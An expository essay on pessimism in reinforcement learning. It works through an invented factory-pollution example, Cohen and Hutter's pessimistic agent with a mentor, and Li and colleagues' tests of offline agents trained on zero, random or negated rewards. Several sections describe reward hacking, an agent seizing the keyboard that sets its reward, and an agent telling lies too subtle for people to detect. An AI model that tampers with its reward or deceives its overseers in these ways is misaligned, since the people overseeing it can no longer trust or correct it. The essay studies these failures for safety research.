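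The variant of MOReL that Li and colleagues analyse instead closes the gap by replacing the reward for the unknown step with a penalty. Cohen and Hutter do something similar in their main safety proof, which relies on a world-model where reward is zero at the step that causes an unprecedented event and at every step after it. An agent can consider such a model possible only if it is unsure about its reward.

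Keeping the rewards small does not always protect the agent. There are at least four ways round the threshold:

- **Payment before the unknown begins.** Suppose the dealer pays 1 point a day for seven days, and the plant runs predictably during that week. The payments are worth 5.2 points at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent whose familiar job pays 0.5 a day, worth 5 in total, accepts. With six days of payments, worth 4.7, it would refuse.
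- **Nothing to lose.** The threshold depends on the value of carrying on. If the plant's lease runs out tomorrow and the agent has one day left at 1 point, an offer of 2 points is enough.
- **Small known chances.** A pessimistic agent still averages over odds it knows. Suppose a familiar action pays 2 points a day, with a known 1 percent chance each day of ending in an unfamiliar state. If the worst case there is zero, the action is worth 18.3, well above the filter's 10. With HALT in place, $\kappa$ has to exceed about 11 before the agent prefers the filter (assuming that it earns nothing on its one unfamiliar step).
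- **Negative rewards.** Zero is only a worst case if the proxy cannot go below it. Suppose the proxy counts running costs, at −1 a day, and nothing else. Carrying on is worth −10, so an agent that counts unfamiliar futures as zero would be glad to reach one. The cut-off that Fang and colleagues use would have this effect unless their other penalty outweighed it.

I think small known chances of reaching an unfamiliar state matter most in practice. A designer can cap rewards and choose a large $\kappa$, but most useful activities carry some such chance. If $\kappa$ is large enough to make the agent avoid all these activities, the agent may do very little.

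### When every plausible outcome scores well

The proxy in the solvent example left out the river. A proxy that includes a measure of the harm can do worse. Suppose the owner installs a pollution meter at the outlet and adds up to 4 points to the reward for a clean reading. Filtering leaves traces in the water, so it earns 1 point for output and 3 for the reading. The agent could instead pump the wastewater into an abandoned mine shaft, which nobody has tried. The shaft might hold, or it might leak into the town's drinking water. In either case nothing flows past the meter, so using the shaft earns 1 point for output and all 4 for the reading.

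Under every plausible rule the shaft scores 50 and the filter 40, so an agent that plans for the worst case over transitions sends the waste underground. The novelty penalty of 5 a day reduces the shaft's score to 0, so the penalised agent keeps filtering. Suppose the owner then multiplies the meter's weight by ten to protect the river. Filtering now scores 31 a day and the shaft 41. After penalties the totals are 309.5 and 360, so the penalised agent chooses the shaft too. The change weakened the penalty because a penalty's strength depends on its size relative to the proxy rewards available.

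Proxies fitted to human judgments are especially unreliable in unfamiliar states, because they score every state, including those unlike any that a person has judged. Some of these scores will be far too high, and an agent that searches widely for high scores will tend to find them. Pessimism about transitions does not help, since the agent may correctly predict where its plan leads.

Better predictions of the dynamics can make this worse. Kidambi and colleagues count a state-action pair as known if they can guarantee that the learned transition probabilities are accurate there, whether or not the pair occurs in the data. They expect larger datasets and better representations, such as ones based on physics, to strengthen these guarantees. That helps when the reward is correct. But when the reward is a learned proxy, stronger guarantees can remove the penalty for entering a state in which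 nobody has ever judged an outcome, even though the proxy's reward there is still a guess.

### When the plausible set leaves out the disaster

A pessimistic agent can only guard against outcomes that appear in its set of models, and a set of fixed size around a nominal model can easily be too narrow. Suppose the plant that draws its water from the river has a nominal model fitted to years of filtering, and that model gives solvent use no chance of closing the plant. If the designer lets the adversary move at most 10 percent of the probability to other outcomes, the worst rule in the set has a 10 percent daily chance of closure. The solvent is worth 15.8 under that rule, as before, so the agent uses it even if the real chance of closure is 100 percent.

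The choice of distance can matter more than its size. Dam and colleagues allow several measures, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence and total variation, which counts how much probability has moved. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, in its usual direction, is infinite for any rule that gives some probability to an outcome with zero probability under the nominal model, so no finite radius can bring the closure into the set. Dam and colleagues also let the adversary vary the rewards, but this need not help. If the average reward can fall by half a point a day for every action, the solvent drops from 30 to 25 and the filter from 10 to 5, and the agent still prefers the solvent. Using the same allowance for every action ignores that the agent knows one action far better than the other.

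This is a concrete example of Cohen and Hutter's complaint that robust planning assumes approximate knowledge of the dynamics everywhere. Data-dependent sets of models avoid the problem in principle, because the models' predictions can differ wherever there are no records. But someone still has to supply the models, and if none of them allows for a solvent that corrodes the pumps, the agent cannot plan for it, however pessimistic it is.

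Novelty penalties have a similar weakness, because the agent has to detect that a state is unfamiliar. The idealised definition of a known state-action pair requires checking the learned model against the true dynamics, but Li and colleagues point out that a learner cannot do this directly. They instead use the largest disagreement between any two models that fit the data, which is closer to what practical versions of MOReL do. If all the models in a practical ensemble make the same error about a state, their predictions will agree and the agent will treat the state as known. Fang and colleagues describe a related problem with detectors trained to tell real next states from fake ones. If the fakes are random noise, they are too easy to spot, and the detector never learns to respond to small departures from the data, so Fang and colleagues train on fakes that are close to real states.

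### Conditions for the reply to hold

The argument from unfamiliar states works for a given harmful action if four conditions are met together:

1. The agent registers the result as unfamiliar. Its description of the world must include something that the action changes, and its models or detector must react to the change.
2. The agent gives that result a low value. It does this either because it marks down unfamiliar results whatever the proxy says, by more than the proxy could pay there, or because some plausible rule makes the harm cut the proxy total deeply enough.
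3. The points it can collect before the unfamiliar part begins, together with the worst case afterwards, come to less than the value of carrying on. If the action reaches the unfamiliar part only by a small known chance, the worst case must be bad enough to count after the agent has multiplied it by that chance.
4. The agent has something familiar to carry on with that scores reasonably well and does no serious harm itself.

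A large enough novelty penalty can meet the second condition, and usually the third, even if no one corrects the proxy. An agent that has a known reward function and plans for the worst-case transitions meets the second condition only for disasters that would also sharply lower its score.

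## What changes if the agent is also unsure how its reward signal works?

The factory's agent used the untested solvent because it knew what reward it would get and its reward formula left out the river. Suppose instead that the agent has no formula and only observes a reward signal, a number that appears on a screen each evening. It can't rule out that the number will drop to zero the first time it uses the solvent, since it has no particular evidence for or against this. Cohen and Hutter built a safety guarantee on this kind of uncertainty.

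### How the agent chooses between acting and asking

At every step, the agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value, $Y$, across those models. To decide whether to follow this policy or ask the mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and computes the value $X$ of letting that mentor act in that world. It also draws a random positive number $Z$. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y$ is exactly zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

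Cohen and Hutter use rewards between 0 and 1 and multiply values by $1-\gamma$, so a policy that earns 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5, not 5 as in the earlier examples with $\gamma = 0.9$. They also assume that the real reward never falls below some small positive amount, although the agent considers a reward of zero possible.

To see what $\beta$ does, suppose a new action is worth 1 according to a model with weight 0.9, and 0 according to a model with weight 0.1. A familiar action is worth 0.5 according to both. At $\beta = 0.95$, the first model's weight is less than $\beta$, so the agent keeps both models. The new action's worst case is then 0, and the agent refuses it. At $\beta = 0.85$, the first model's weight is more than $\beta$, so the second model drops out and the agent takes the new action. An agent that averaged over the two models would also take it, since 0.9 is more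 than 0.5. A model that drops out has no influence on the choice, however bad the outcome it predicts.

### Why the agent leaves unprecedented things alone

Cohen and Hutter define an event as a set of histories that each end in an action. "The agent uses the solvent for the first time" is an event. So is "the agent takes an action that will probably poison the river within ten years", which happens when the agent acts, not when the river is poisoned. Their main safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has not happened yet and that a program can check from the history with little enough computation. The mentor might make $E$ happen, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to do so, even if nobody has described $E$ to the agent or thought of it.

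The proof depends on one hypothesis, $\mu_E$, which agrees with the true world-model $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

1. **The agent has $\mu_E$ among its hypotheses.** Its collection includes every world-model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory. A program for $\mu_E$ only has to run $\mu$ and check at each step whether $E$ has happened. Write $w(\mu)$ and $w(\mu_E)$ for the starting weights of the two models, and $c_E$ for the ratio $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$.
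2. **The ratio stays at $c_E$ until $E$ happens.** Up to then the two models give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor.
3. **The true model probably never loses much weight.** The chance that its weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. This is because one divided by the weight behaves like the price of a share in a fair market, which neither rises nor falls on average. If the price had more than a $1/c$ chance of rising $c$-fold, a buyer could wait for the rise, sell, and make a profit on average.
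4. **The agent keeps $\mu_E$ while its weight is above $1-\beta$.** All the other models together then weigh less than $\beta$, so the agent can't get past $\beta$ without it.
5. **While the agent keeps $\mu_E$, it won't cause $E$.** Any policy that starts by causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. If another policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers that one. If no policy does, then $Y = 0$ and the mentor decides.

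So the agent can cause $E$ only if the weight of $\mu_E$ has first fallen to $1-\beta$, which means that the weight of $\mu$ has fallen to $(1-\beta)/c_E$. By step 3, the probability of this is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

If $w(\mu) = 0.5$ and $c_E = 2^{-20}$, then for a failure chance of at most 1 percent, $1-\beta$ has to be about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, or $\beta$ about 0.999999995. The ratio $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$ if the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit of program and adding $E$ takes 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. If $E$ needs 25 characters, or 200 bits, $1-\beta$ has to be about $3 \times 10^{-63}$.

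The proof gives a guarantee at these values, but a lower $\beta$ may be enough in practice. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while before the agent starts, which would raise the weight of $\mu$. But this can't raise $c_E$, because both models fit the records from before $E$ equally well.

The hypothesis $\mu_E$ changes only the rewards. After $E$, the plant runs and the river lives or dies just as it would under $\mu$, and only the number on the screen differs. $\mu_E$ also includes no explanation of why $E$ might be bad, so the agent doesn't need to foresee the harm. If we divide the factory's scores by 3 so that they fit between 0 and 1, filtering earns a reward of 1/3 a day and the solvent earns 1. But under $\mu_E$ the first use of the solvent is worth 0, so the agent filters. For the same reason, it would also refuse a solvent that cleaned the river.

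The description of the event matters. A program that checks whether an action will probably poison the river has to contain a model of the river, which could take thousands of bits. Checking for "first use of a new chemical" takes far fewer bits and covers the same action. The agent can therefore avoid a complicated catastrophe at a reasonable $\beta$ if the catastrophe comes with something new that is simple to describe.

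These world-models also depend on the whole history, which helps with an earlier problem. When the factory's log recorded only pumps, valves and costs, the thirtieth consecutive day of bypassing looked just like the 23 isolated days on record. An agent that remembers its history can tell them apart by counting consecutive bypass days. "Thirty bypass days in a row" is an event with a short description, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't be the first to cause it.

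### Can doubt about the dynamics do the same job?

If the agent is given its reward function in advance, as a formula that scores each observation, this rules out $\mu_E$, which keeps the observations and changes their scores. The dynamics can then deter the agent only if they produce observations that the formula scores badly.

So replace $\mu_E$ with a model $\nu_E$ that agrees with $\mu$ until $E$ happens. From then on, whatever the agent does, $\nu_E$ predicts the observation with the lowest score at every step. The first four steps of the proof go through with a new ratio $w(\nu_E)/w(\mu)$. For the fifth, let $m$ be the most that the agent can still earn under $\nu_E$ once it causes $E$, and let $V$ be the best worst-case value among policies whose next action doesn't cause $E$. The agent leaves $E$ alone if

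$$m < V$$

With an unknown reward signal, $m$ was always zero. With a formula it is zero if the score depends only on observations and some observation scores zero. (If no policy gets above $m$, the agent has to ask the mentor, so the rule for asking needs a matching change.)

Suppose the factory's formula uses only a meter reading of the plant's output. The agent can consider the hypothesis that the first use of the solvent stops the meter for good. This hypothesis is no more realistic than one in which the screen goes to zero, but it protects the river just as well. The agent may need a higher $\beta$, because the program for this hypothesis also has to produce the worst observation. If that takes ten more bits, $1-\beta$ has to be about a thousand times smaller.

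The robust agent in the earlier solvent example therefore failed partly because it considered only a narrow set of plausible dynamics. An agent that considers every computable rule for the dynamics can be very cautious even if it is certain of its reward function. But this caution fails in some ordinary cases.

One is a formula that rewards the action itself. The solvent's supplier guarantees the savings whatever happens next, so $m$ is 1, the maximum on the rescaled scores. $V$ is below 1 because even one day of filtering scores only 1/3, so no dynamics can make the solvent look worse than the filter.

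Another is a formula that gives every observation the same score, so $m$ equals $V$ and the agent is indifferent. But if the agent doesn't know how the signal works, it can't rule out that a screen that has shown 0.5 every evening will show 0 after something unprecedented, so it sticks to what it has seen. Li and colleagues found a similar preference for familiar actions in offline learners with uninformative rewards.

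The third case is the most common, because designers usually restrict the dynamics on purpose. They allow only rules close to a fitted model, or they build in physics and chemistry. Such restrictions exclude the hypothesis that pouring a new solvent into a tank will freeze a meter forever. Excluding strange hypotheses like this improves the agent's predictions, but those hypotheses also kept the agent away from the solvent. The agent can still be unsure about an observed reward, because chemistry doesn't determine what number the operators will send.

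### What the guarantees still allow

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the limit, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's in observed reward, and the probability that the agent asks for help goes to zero. Suppose the mentor filters on 99 days out of 100 and opens the bypass on the other. On the factory's original scores, the mentor averages 1.01 points a day in proxy reward and 0.91 in true reward. An agent that opens the bypass every day satisfies this performance guarantee, averaging 2 points in proxy reward and −8 in true reward.

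A corollary of the safety theorem comes closer to what the designers would want. As $\beta$ approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action that the mentor would never take in the same circumstances. To prove this, let $E$ be "an action to which the mentor gives probability zero". The mentor never causes $E$, and the agent is never the first to, so $E$ never happens. (Like the theorem, this assumes that a program can check for $E$ with little enough computation.) Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later pursued the same aim in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), using a cautious imitation of the mentor that asks for help when unsure. But the corollary covers only actions that the mentor has no chance of taking. If the factory's mentor decides at random each morning, with a 1 percent chance of bypassing, then bypassing is something the mentor might do on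 any day, and the corollary doesn't cover it.

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether the agent would at least become indistinguishable from the mentor as $\beta$ approached 1, and they found a counterexample. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. These are the factory's scores for bypass and filter, divided by 2. Cohen and Hutter proved that, for every $\beta$, the agent takes the higher-reward action strictly more than half the time in the long run.

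The proof uses the performance guarantee, which requires the agent's value to eventually stay at about 0.75 or higher at every step, because the mentor's policy is worth 0.75. Each time the agent filters, its first reward is only 1/2. If it strictly alternated from there, its value would be 0.737 at $\gamma = 0.9$, which is too low, so it must bypass on more than half of the days that follow. With this discount factor, the constants in the proof give a long-run bypass share of at least 51 percent. An agent whose kept models all had the payoffs right would bypass every day.

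Suppose that bypassing does damage that the score doesn't record. The river recovers as long as the total number of bypass days stays below 100 plus 50.5 percent of all days so far. If the total exceeds that limit, the fish die out. A mentor who decides by coin toss each day has at most about a 2 percent chance of ever exceeding it, but the agent is certain to exceed it eventually because it bypasses on 51 percent of days.

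This is consistent with the safety theorem, even though crossing the line is an unprecedented event with a fairly short description, because the theorem exempts actions that the mentor takes. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent probably won't cross the line itself. Right at the line, it has to filter next, so its best safe policy is worth slightly less than the mentor's 0.75, and it occasionally asks for help. The mentor tosses the coin without checking the river, and eventually the result is a bypass, which crosses the line because the agent has already used up the river's margin. Crossing the line then has a precedent, so the theorem no longer covers the agent doing it.

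Cohen and Hutter raise a related worry about other designs, in which a mentor watches the agent and steps in when there is danger. They note that the mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have stumbled into it alone. A mentor to their own agent can face the same problem. A mentor who monitored the river and always filtered at the line would prevent the harm, since the agent would have no precedent for crossing it. But the guarantee then depends on how much the mentor knows about the river, and designers who left the river out of the reward may well have chosen a mentor who overlooks it too.

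### Doubt about the signal and doubt about what people want

Being unsure about the reward signal helps against reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of whatever produces its reward. Suppose operators watch the agent's work and type its reward on a keyboard. Cohen and Hutter compare two hypotheses the agent might have. One is that the reward reflects how satisfied the operators are, and the other is that it is whatever number someone enters on the keyboard. Both make the same predictions as long as nobody interferes. But under the second, the agent's best plan is to seize the keyboard and keep control of it, which could require controlling a great deal of other infrastructure.

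More evidence of the normal kind doesn't settle how the reward signal works. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that no observation can refute this conclusion.

Suppose the keyboard hypothesis has weight 0.7 and the satisfaction hypothesis 0.3. Honest work is worth 0.6 under both. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, because it would horrify the operators. An agent that averages over the two hypotheses assigns the takeover a value of 0.7 and goes ahead. A pessimistic agent with $\beta$ at 0.7 or above keeps both hypotheses, values the takeover at 0, and does the work. Cohen and Hutter add that an ordinary Bayesian agent might also tamper to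 find out which hypothesis is right. They present all of this as an informal argument and say they have not settled the matter.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* about systems that predict harm and block dangerous actions. They compare a theory that predicts when harm has occurred with one that predicts when harm is recorded. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well. A cautious enough system will probably keep considering both, so it can avoid a first instance of tampering with the records. But once the recording fails, the data come from the faulty process and tend to favour the wrong theory, the one that predicts recorded harm, perhaps dramatically.

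Something like that failure happened in the factory on the first bypass day. One hypothesis is that the number on the screen measures what the designers really want, including a healthy river. It predicts a low number after a bypass, but the screen shows a high one. If the hypothesis allows a 1 percent chance of this happening through a typing error, each bypass day cuts its weight by a factor of 100 relative to a rival that predicted the high number. If the two start at 0.3 and 0.7, the first falls below $5 \times 10^{-9}$ after four of the 23 bypass days in the log, and even the extremely pessimistic agent from the earlier calculation drops it. The satisfaction hypothesis survives, but it doesn't help the river if the operators are satisfied with cheap output and never look at the water.

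To protect the river here, the agent would have to treat a high reward as fallible evidence of what people want rather than as the goal itself.

The same limit applies to Cohen's more practical proposal in a later forum post, *safety cases for pessimism*. In this proposal, an adversary learns a world-model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model, where it can try actions that nobody has taken in the real world. The agent becomes more pessimistic if the adversary's model is allowed to fit the data less closely.

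Cohen uses this to argue that such an agent won't lie. Suppose the training data contain many lies, all of which earned the lowest reward. The most likely explanation may be that only lies people can detect get punished. But the adversary can choose a model in which every lie gets punished, including those too subtle for humans to catch. An agent trained in that model learns not to tell those subtle lies either. Cohen makes the same argument about tampering with feedback.

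The argument needs data in which lying was always punished, which Cohen considers easy to provide. It may be easy for lies that designers plant and label themselves, but it is harder with records of real use, because some lies will have fooled the people who gave the rewards. Each rewarded lie counts against the model in which all lies are punished, just as each bypass day counted against the hypothesis that protected the river. With enough rewarded lies, the adversary can only choose a model that punishes just the detectable ones. If the designers haven't noticed that their reward is wrong, the records contain no punishment at all. In the factory, every record of a bypass comes with a high reward, and the adversary has to fit those records too.

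### What does a high β cost?

For every harmless novelty, there is a hypothesis like the one that stops the agent from using the solvent. Cohen's example is the possibility that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. A very pessimistic agent keeps such hypotheses until something refutes them, so it may have to leave many decisions to the mentor.

If the mentor takes a ferry on a Tuesday and the reward stays above zero, that single demonstration refutes the model that predicted a reward of zero with certainty. But there can be many such models. There are about a million 20-bit strings, and at the $\beta$ calculated earlier the agent could keep a hypothesis for each. If only one in a hundred described a separate harmless novelty, the mentor would have to demonstrate more than 10,000 novelties. The probability of asking does eventually go to zero, but Cohen and Hutter have no bound on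 how long this takes. They explain that bounds on an agent's total losses are impossible in general environments, since an environment may contain traps that no agent could know about beforehand.

Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform many human mentors. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to notice and use patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real, given what those people have seen. An agent with $\beta = 0.99$ should be able to use such patterns, but the safety example needed a much higher $\beta$. With $w(\mu) = 0.5$ and $c_E = 2^{-20}$, the bound on the failure probability at $\beta = 0.99$ is about 21,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Even if $\mu_E$ started out as likely as the truth, the bound would be 2 percent. At $\beta = 0.999999995$ the guarantee is good, but the agent may use only patterns that it thinks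 have less than about a five-in-a-billion chance of being false, and it is much less clear that people overlook many of those.

Shah made this objection in his comment on the paper. He noted, as Cohen had, that an agent with $\beta$ high enough for people to trust it might always defer to the mentor, which would make it useless. He also doubted that a method that uses no information about human values can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He still thought the approach was worth pointing out.

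A small experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows the trade-off. Their agent plays a slot machine with ten arms for up to 25 rounds. It knows some features of each arm but must learn from the payouts which features lead to higher rewards. If a payout exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. A guardrail keeps a set of plausible theories and blocks an arm if the chance of an explosion is above a threshold under any of them.

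Over 10,000 episodes, the most cautious setting blocked almost every arm, so few episodes ended in explosions but the agent earned little. The least cautious setting rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over the theories. The guardrail had an advantage over Cohen and Hutter's agent because the researchers had specified what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help reduce it.

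In his forum post, Cohen proposes being pessimistic only about certain questions. An agent could assume the worst about "Am I telling a lie right now?" but rely on the average for questions about ferries, which would make it far more useful. But someone would have to list the dangerous questions in advance, and the main appeal of the 2020 agent was that it didn't need such a list. Cohen also suggests making the bad hypotheses more complex, so that the agent needs less pessimism to be safe.

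Cohen argues that if pessimism holds an agent back too much, the failure is at least graceful rather than catastrophic. That seems right when the mentor's decisions are safe. But in the factory, an agent that always asks would leave the operators running the plant as before, and they would still open the bypass one day in a hundred.

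## What happened when cautious agents were trained on wrong rewards?

The numbers in the factory example are invented, and real learning algorithms only approximate the pessimism in the theorems. Li and colleagues tested real algorithms on plainly wrong rewards. They took standard sets of recorded robot behaviour and replaced the reward at every step with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They then trained agents on the altered records and scored them by the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents, including trial runs to choose settings.

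### Robots that stayed upright

Half of the 30 datasets in this test came from D4RL, a benchmark built on simulated robots. At each step, the one-legged hopper earns a point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps. The two-legged walker2d works similarly. The third robot, halfcheetah, earns reward for running, and its episodes never end early.

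Each robot has five datasets. "Random", "medium" and "expert" come from an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained policy. "Medium-expert" mixes the medium and expert data, and "medium-replay" contains the varied attempts a policy made while learning. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert.

Li and colleagues trained five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI come with proofs that they are pessimistic. IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners, and the decision transformer predicts actions from past sequences and has no notion of pessimism. These are ATAC's scores on seven of the datasets:

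| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
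| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, all three wrong rewards led to better scores than the true one. With the negated reward, the hopper stayed up for 998 steps on average, compared with 457 for the policy that produced the data. It did so even though the negated reward subtracts a point for every step it stays up, which would seem to make falling over at once the best plan. Plain imitation doesn't explain this result, since an agent trained only to copy the recorded actions scored 53.3.

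These results are less surprising given that, before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the hopper or walker2d fell. If they had left the falls in, an agent could have fallen and still stayed within the data. So the agents got useful information about falling from the choice of records, not from the reward labels. The deletion also explains some of the odder comparisons. On hopper-random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with a zero reward, but it scored 18.8 with the true reward once the falls were gone. On walker2d-medium, deleting the falls cut CQL's score with the true reward from 81.4 to 2.1. The deletion alone was therefore enough to cause CQL's collapse, so its score of 2.0 with a zero reward isn't evidence that it failed to cope with a wrong reward.

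Second, the researchers tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each reward. They tried up to four settings, kept the one with the best true score, and reported ten new runs with it (the decision transformer needed no tuning). A designer who has only a wrong reward can't choose a setting this way. Even choosing by the true score was sometimes unreliable. For example, PSPI's chosen setting for hopper-medium-expert with random rewards averaged 101.1 in the tuning runs and 58.8 in the new ones.

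The other 15 datasets came from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. Each dataset had 10 attempts by a competent script and 100 by the same script with noise added. ATAC inserted the peg in 82 percent of tests with the true reward, and in 88, 83 and 92 percent with the zero, random and negated rewards. Imitation succeeded in 58 percent. ATAC did worse at opening the drawer, succeeding in 72 percent of tests with the true reward and in 35, 41 and 69 percent with the wrong ones, while imitation succeeded in 88 percent.

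These results also depended on how the researchers recorded the data. In the original Meta-World, every attempt lasts 500 steps, whether or not it succeeds. Li and colleagues ended an attempt when it succeeded and marked the final state as one where the agent could stay forever. They note that without this marking, the data would not generally favour success.

### The key and the lava

A small grid world from the same paper shows the mechanism. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key on a grid with patches of lava. The true reward is +1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for any other move. Of the 500 episodes in the dataset, 100 follow the best route to the key and 400 walk into the same patch of lava. Lava is therefore well represented in the training data, whereas the robot in the grass-and-dirt example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first meets lava after training.

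An agent that copies the most common action walks into the lava and scores −1.19. Li and colleagues also trained the penalty-based algorithm from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, which gives unrecorded actions the lowest value allowed. It reached the key and scored 0.92, the best possible, whether it was trained on the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

The agent went to the key whichever reward was used because recording stopped whenever an episode touched lava. The records don't show what happened after that, so the algorithm gives the rest of the episode the lowest allowed value. The researchers had set this value below anything the reward in use could produce, so it outweighed even the point that the negated reward gives for touching lava. Only the route to the key stayed within the records for all 20 steps, because episodes that reached the key continued to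 the last step with the agent sitting safely on it.

Suppose the researchers had kept recording after the agent touched the lava, which it can walk through. The data would then have covered both routes to the end. An agent with the negated reward would have had no reason to avoid the lava and would have gained a point by entering it. The gap in the data that protected the agent would have been gone, even though the lava was just as deadly and the algorithm just as pessimistic.

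### When are data "positively biased"?

In Li and colleagues' theory, a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem: it seeks the highest proxy score among policies that never leave the data. Whether the result is any good depends on which policies those are. The data are *positively biased* if every policy that solves this problem also does well by the true reward, for every proxy in some class $\tilde{\mathcal R}$. The researchers measure the bias as $1/\epsilon$, where

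$$\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)} \left[ V^{\pi^*}_r - V^\pi_r \right] \le \epsilon + O(\delta)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\tilde r$ is the proxy, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward, and $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ contains the policies that come within $\delta$ of solving the constrained problem. So $\epsilon$ is roughly the largest loss of true value that a wrong reward from the class can cause, as long as the agent keeps to the data.

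Suppose the factory's log contains records of both filtering and bypassing, and the class includes the cost-saving proxy. Filtering forever is worth 10 and bypassing forever is worth −80, so $\epsilon$ is 90. If someone deletes every record of bypassing, the only policy left is filtering, $\epsilon$ is zero, and the bias is infinite. The agent will then filter even if its reward is the exact opposite of what people want.

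The main theorem combines the two parts to show that, if the data contain the best policy's behaviour, the learner's true value falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon$ plus a term that goes to zero with more pessimism and more data. The learner is also unlikely to do things the data don't cover. Li and colleagues describe offline learning as doubly robust because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data are positively biased.

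The required pessimism can be large. In the proof, the learner must treat rewards as low as $-(K/\delta + 2)$ as possible for an unrecorded action. Here $\delta$ sets how closely the learner must keep to the data, and $K$ bounds the extra proxy value it could gain by slightly violating that constraint. With a discount factor of 0.9, $K$ can be as high as 20. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the learner must then treat a reward of about −2,000 as possible, although recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1.

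The theorem covers three common kinds of data. The first comes from an expert who only does the right thing, so an agent that stays within the data acts like the expert. On halfcheetah-expert, ATAC scored above 92 with every wrong reward. In the second kind, the wrong reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, as with the potential-based bonuses that would have prevented the circling in CoastRunners. In the third, longer episodes are better, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. This often arises when a supervisor stops the recording as soon as things go wrong, even if the policy that produced the data is poor.

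But double robustness gives less protection if both safeguards can fail for the same reason. A supervisor who stops the recording when the hopper falls already knows that falling is bad, whereas the factory's designers missed the harm from bypassing in both the reward and the log.

### Where the wrong reward won

Every recorded halfcheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, with none cut short by a fall, so staying within the data doesn't favor good running over bad. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC scored 41 to 43 when trained on the wrong rewards, close to imitation's 42.2.

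The medium-expert mixture is more revealing because it contains plenty of both half-trained behaviour, which scores 40.7 on this robot, and expert behaviour, which scores 88.1. With the true reward, ATAC scored 91.5. With the negated reward, ATAC scored 41.0, PSPI 42.2, IQL 37.9 and CQL 42.4. All four scored about the same as the half-trained behaviour, as an agent would if it pursued the wrong reward without leaving the data. As in the factory example with two well-recorded outlets, caution did not stop the agents from choosing the wrong option. The decision transformer still scored 78.3 with the negated reward, perhaps because it doesn't explicitly maximise reward.

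Training on the medium-replay data failed in a different way. These data come from many policies, so they include many ways of staying upright. With the negated reward, PSPI stayed up for all 1,000 steps of every episode on hopper-medium-replay but scored only 31.0, compared with 101.4 for the true reward. On D4RL's scale, 31.0 is about 990 points, and staying upright for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 by itself, so the robot must have barely moved. Caution kept it from falling, but only the reward could have trained it to go anywhere.

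An agent that solved the constrained problem exactly with a negated reward would find the worst policy the data allow, so no other wrong reward could lead it to a worse one. Real algorithms don't solve the problem exactly, and on halfcheetah-medium-replay, ATAC did worse with random rewards (31.1) than with negated ones (40.3). Li and colleagues therefore estimate a dataset's bias by taking the lowest of the three wrong-reward scores and dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the lowest score. With 100 as the best score, the estimate is about 12 for hopper-medium and about 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium. Calculating it requires the true reward, so researchers can use it to grade a benchmark but not to certify a dataset whose true reward nobody has written down.

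Based on these failures, the researchers warn that a broad dataset can make an agent more sensitive to a wrong reward, because the agent uses that reward to choose among more behaviours. The same breadth raises the best score the agent can reach with the true reward. They point out that their warning goes against the field's usual advice to collect data that are as exploratory as possible.

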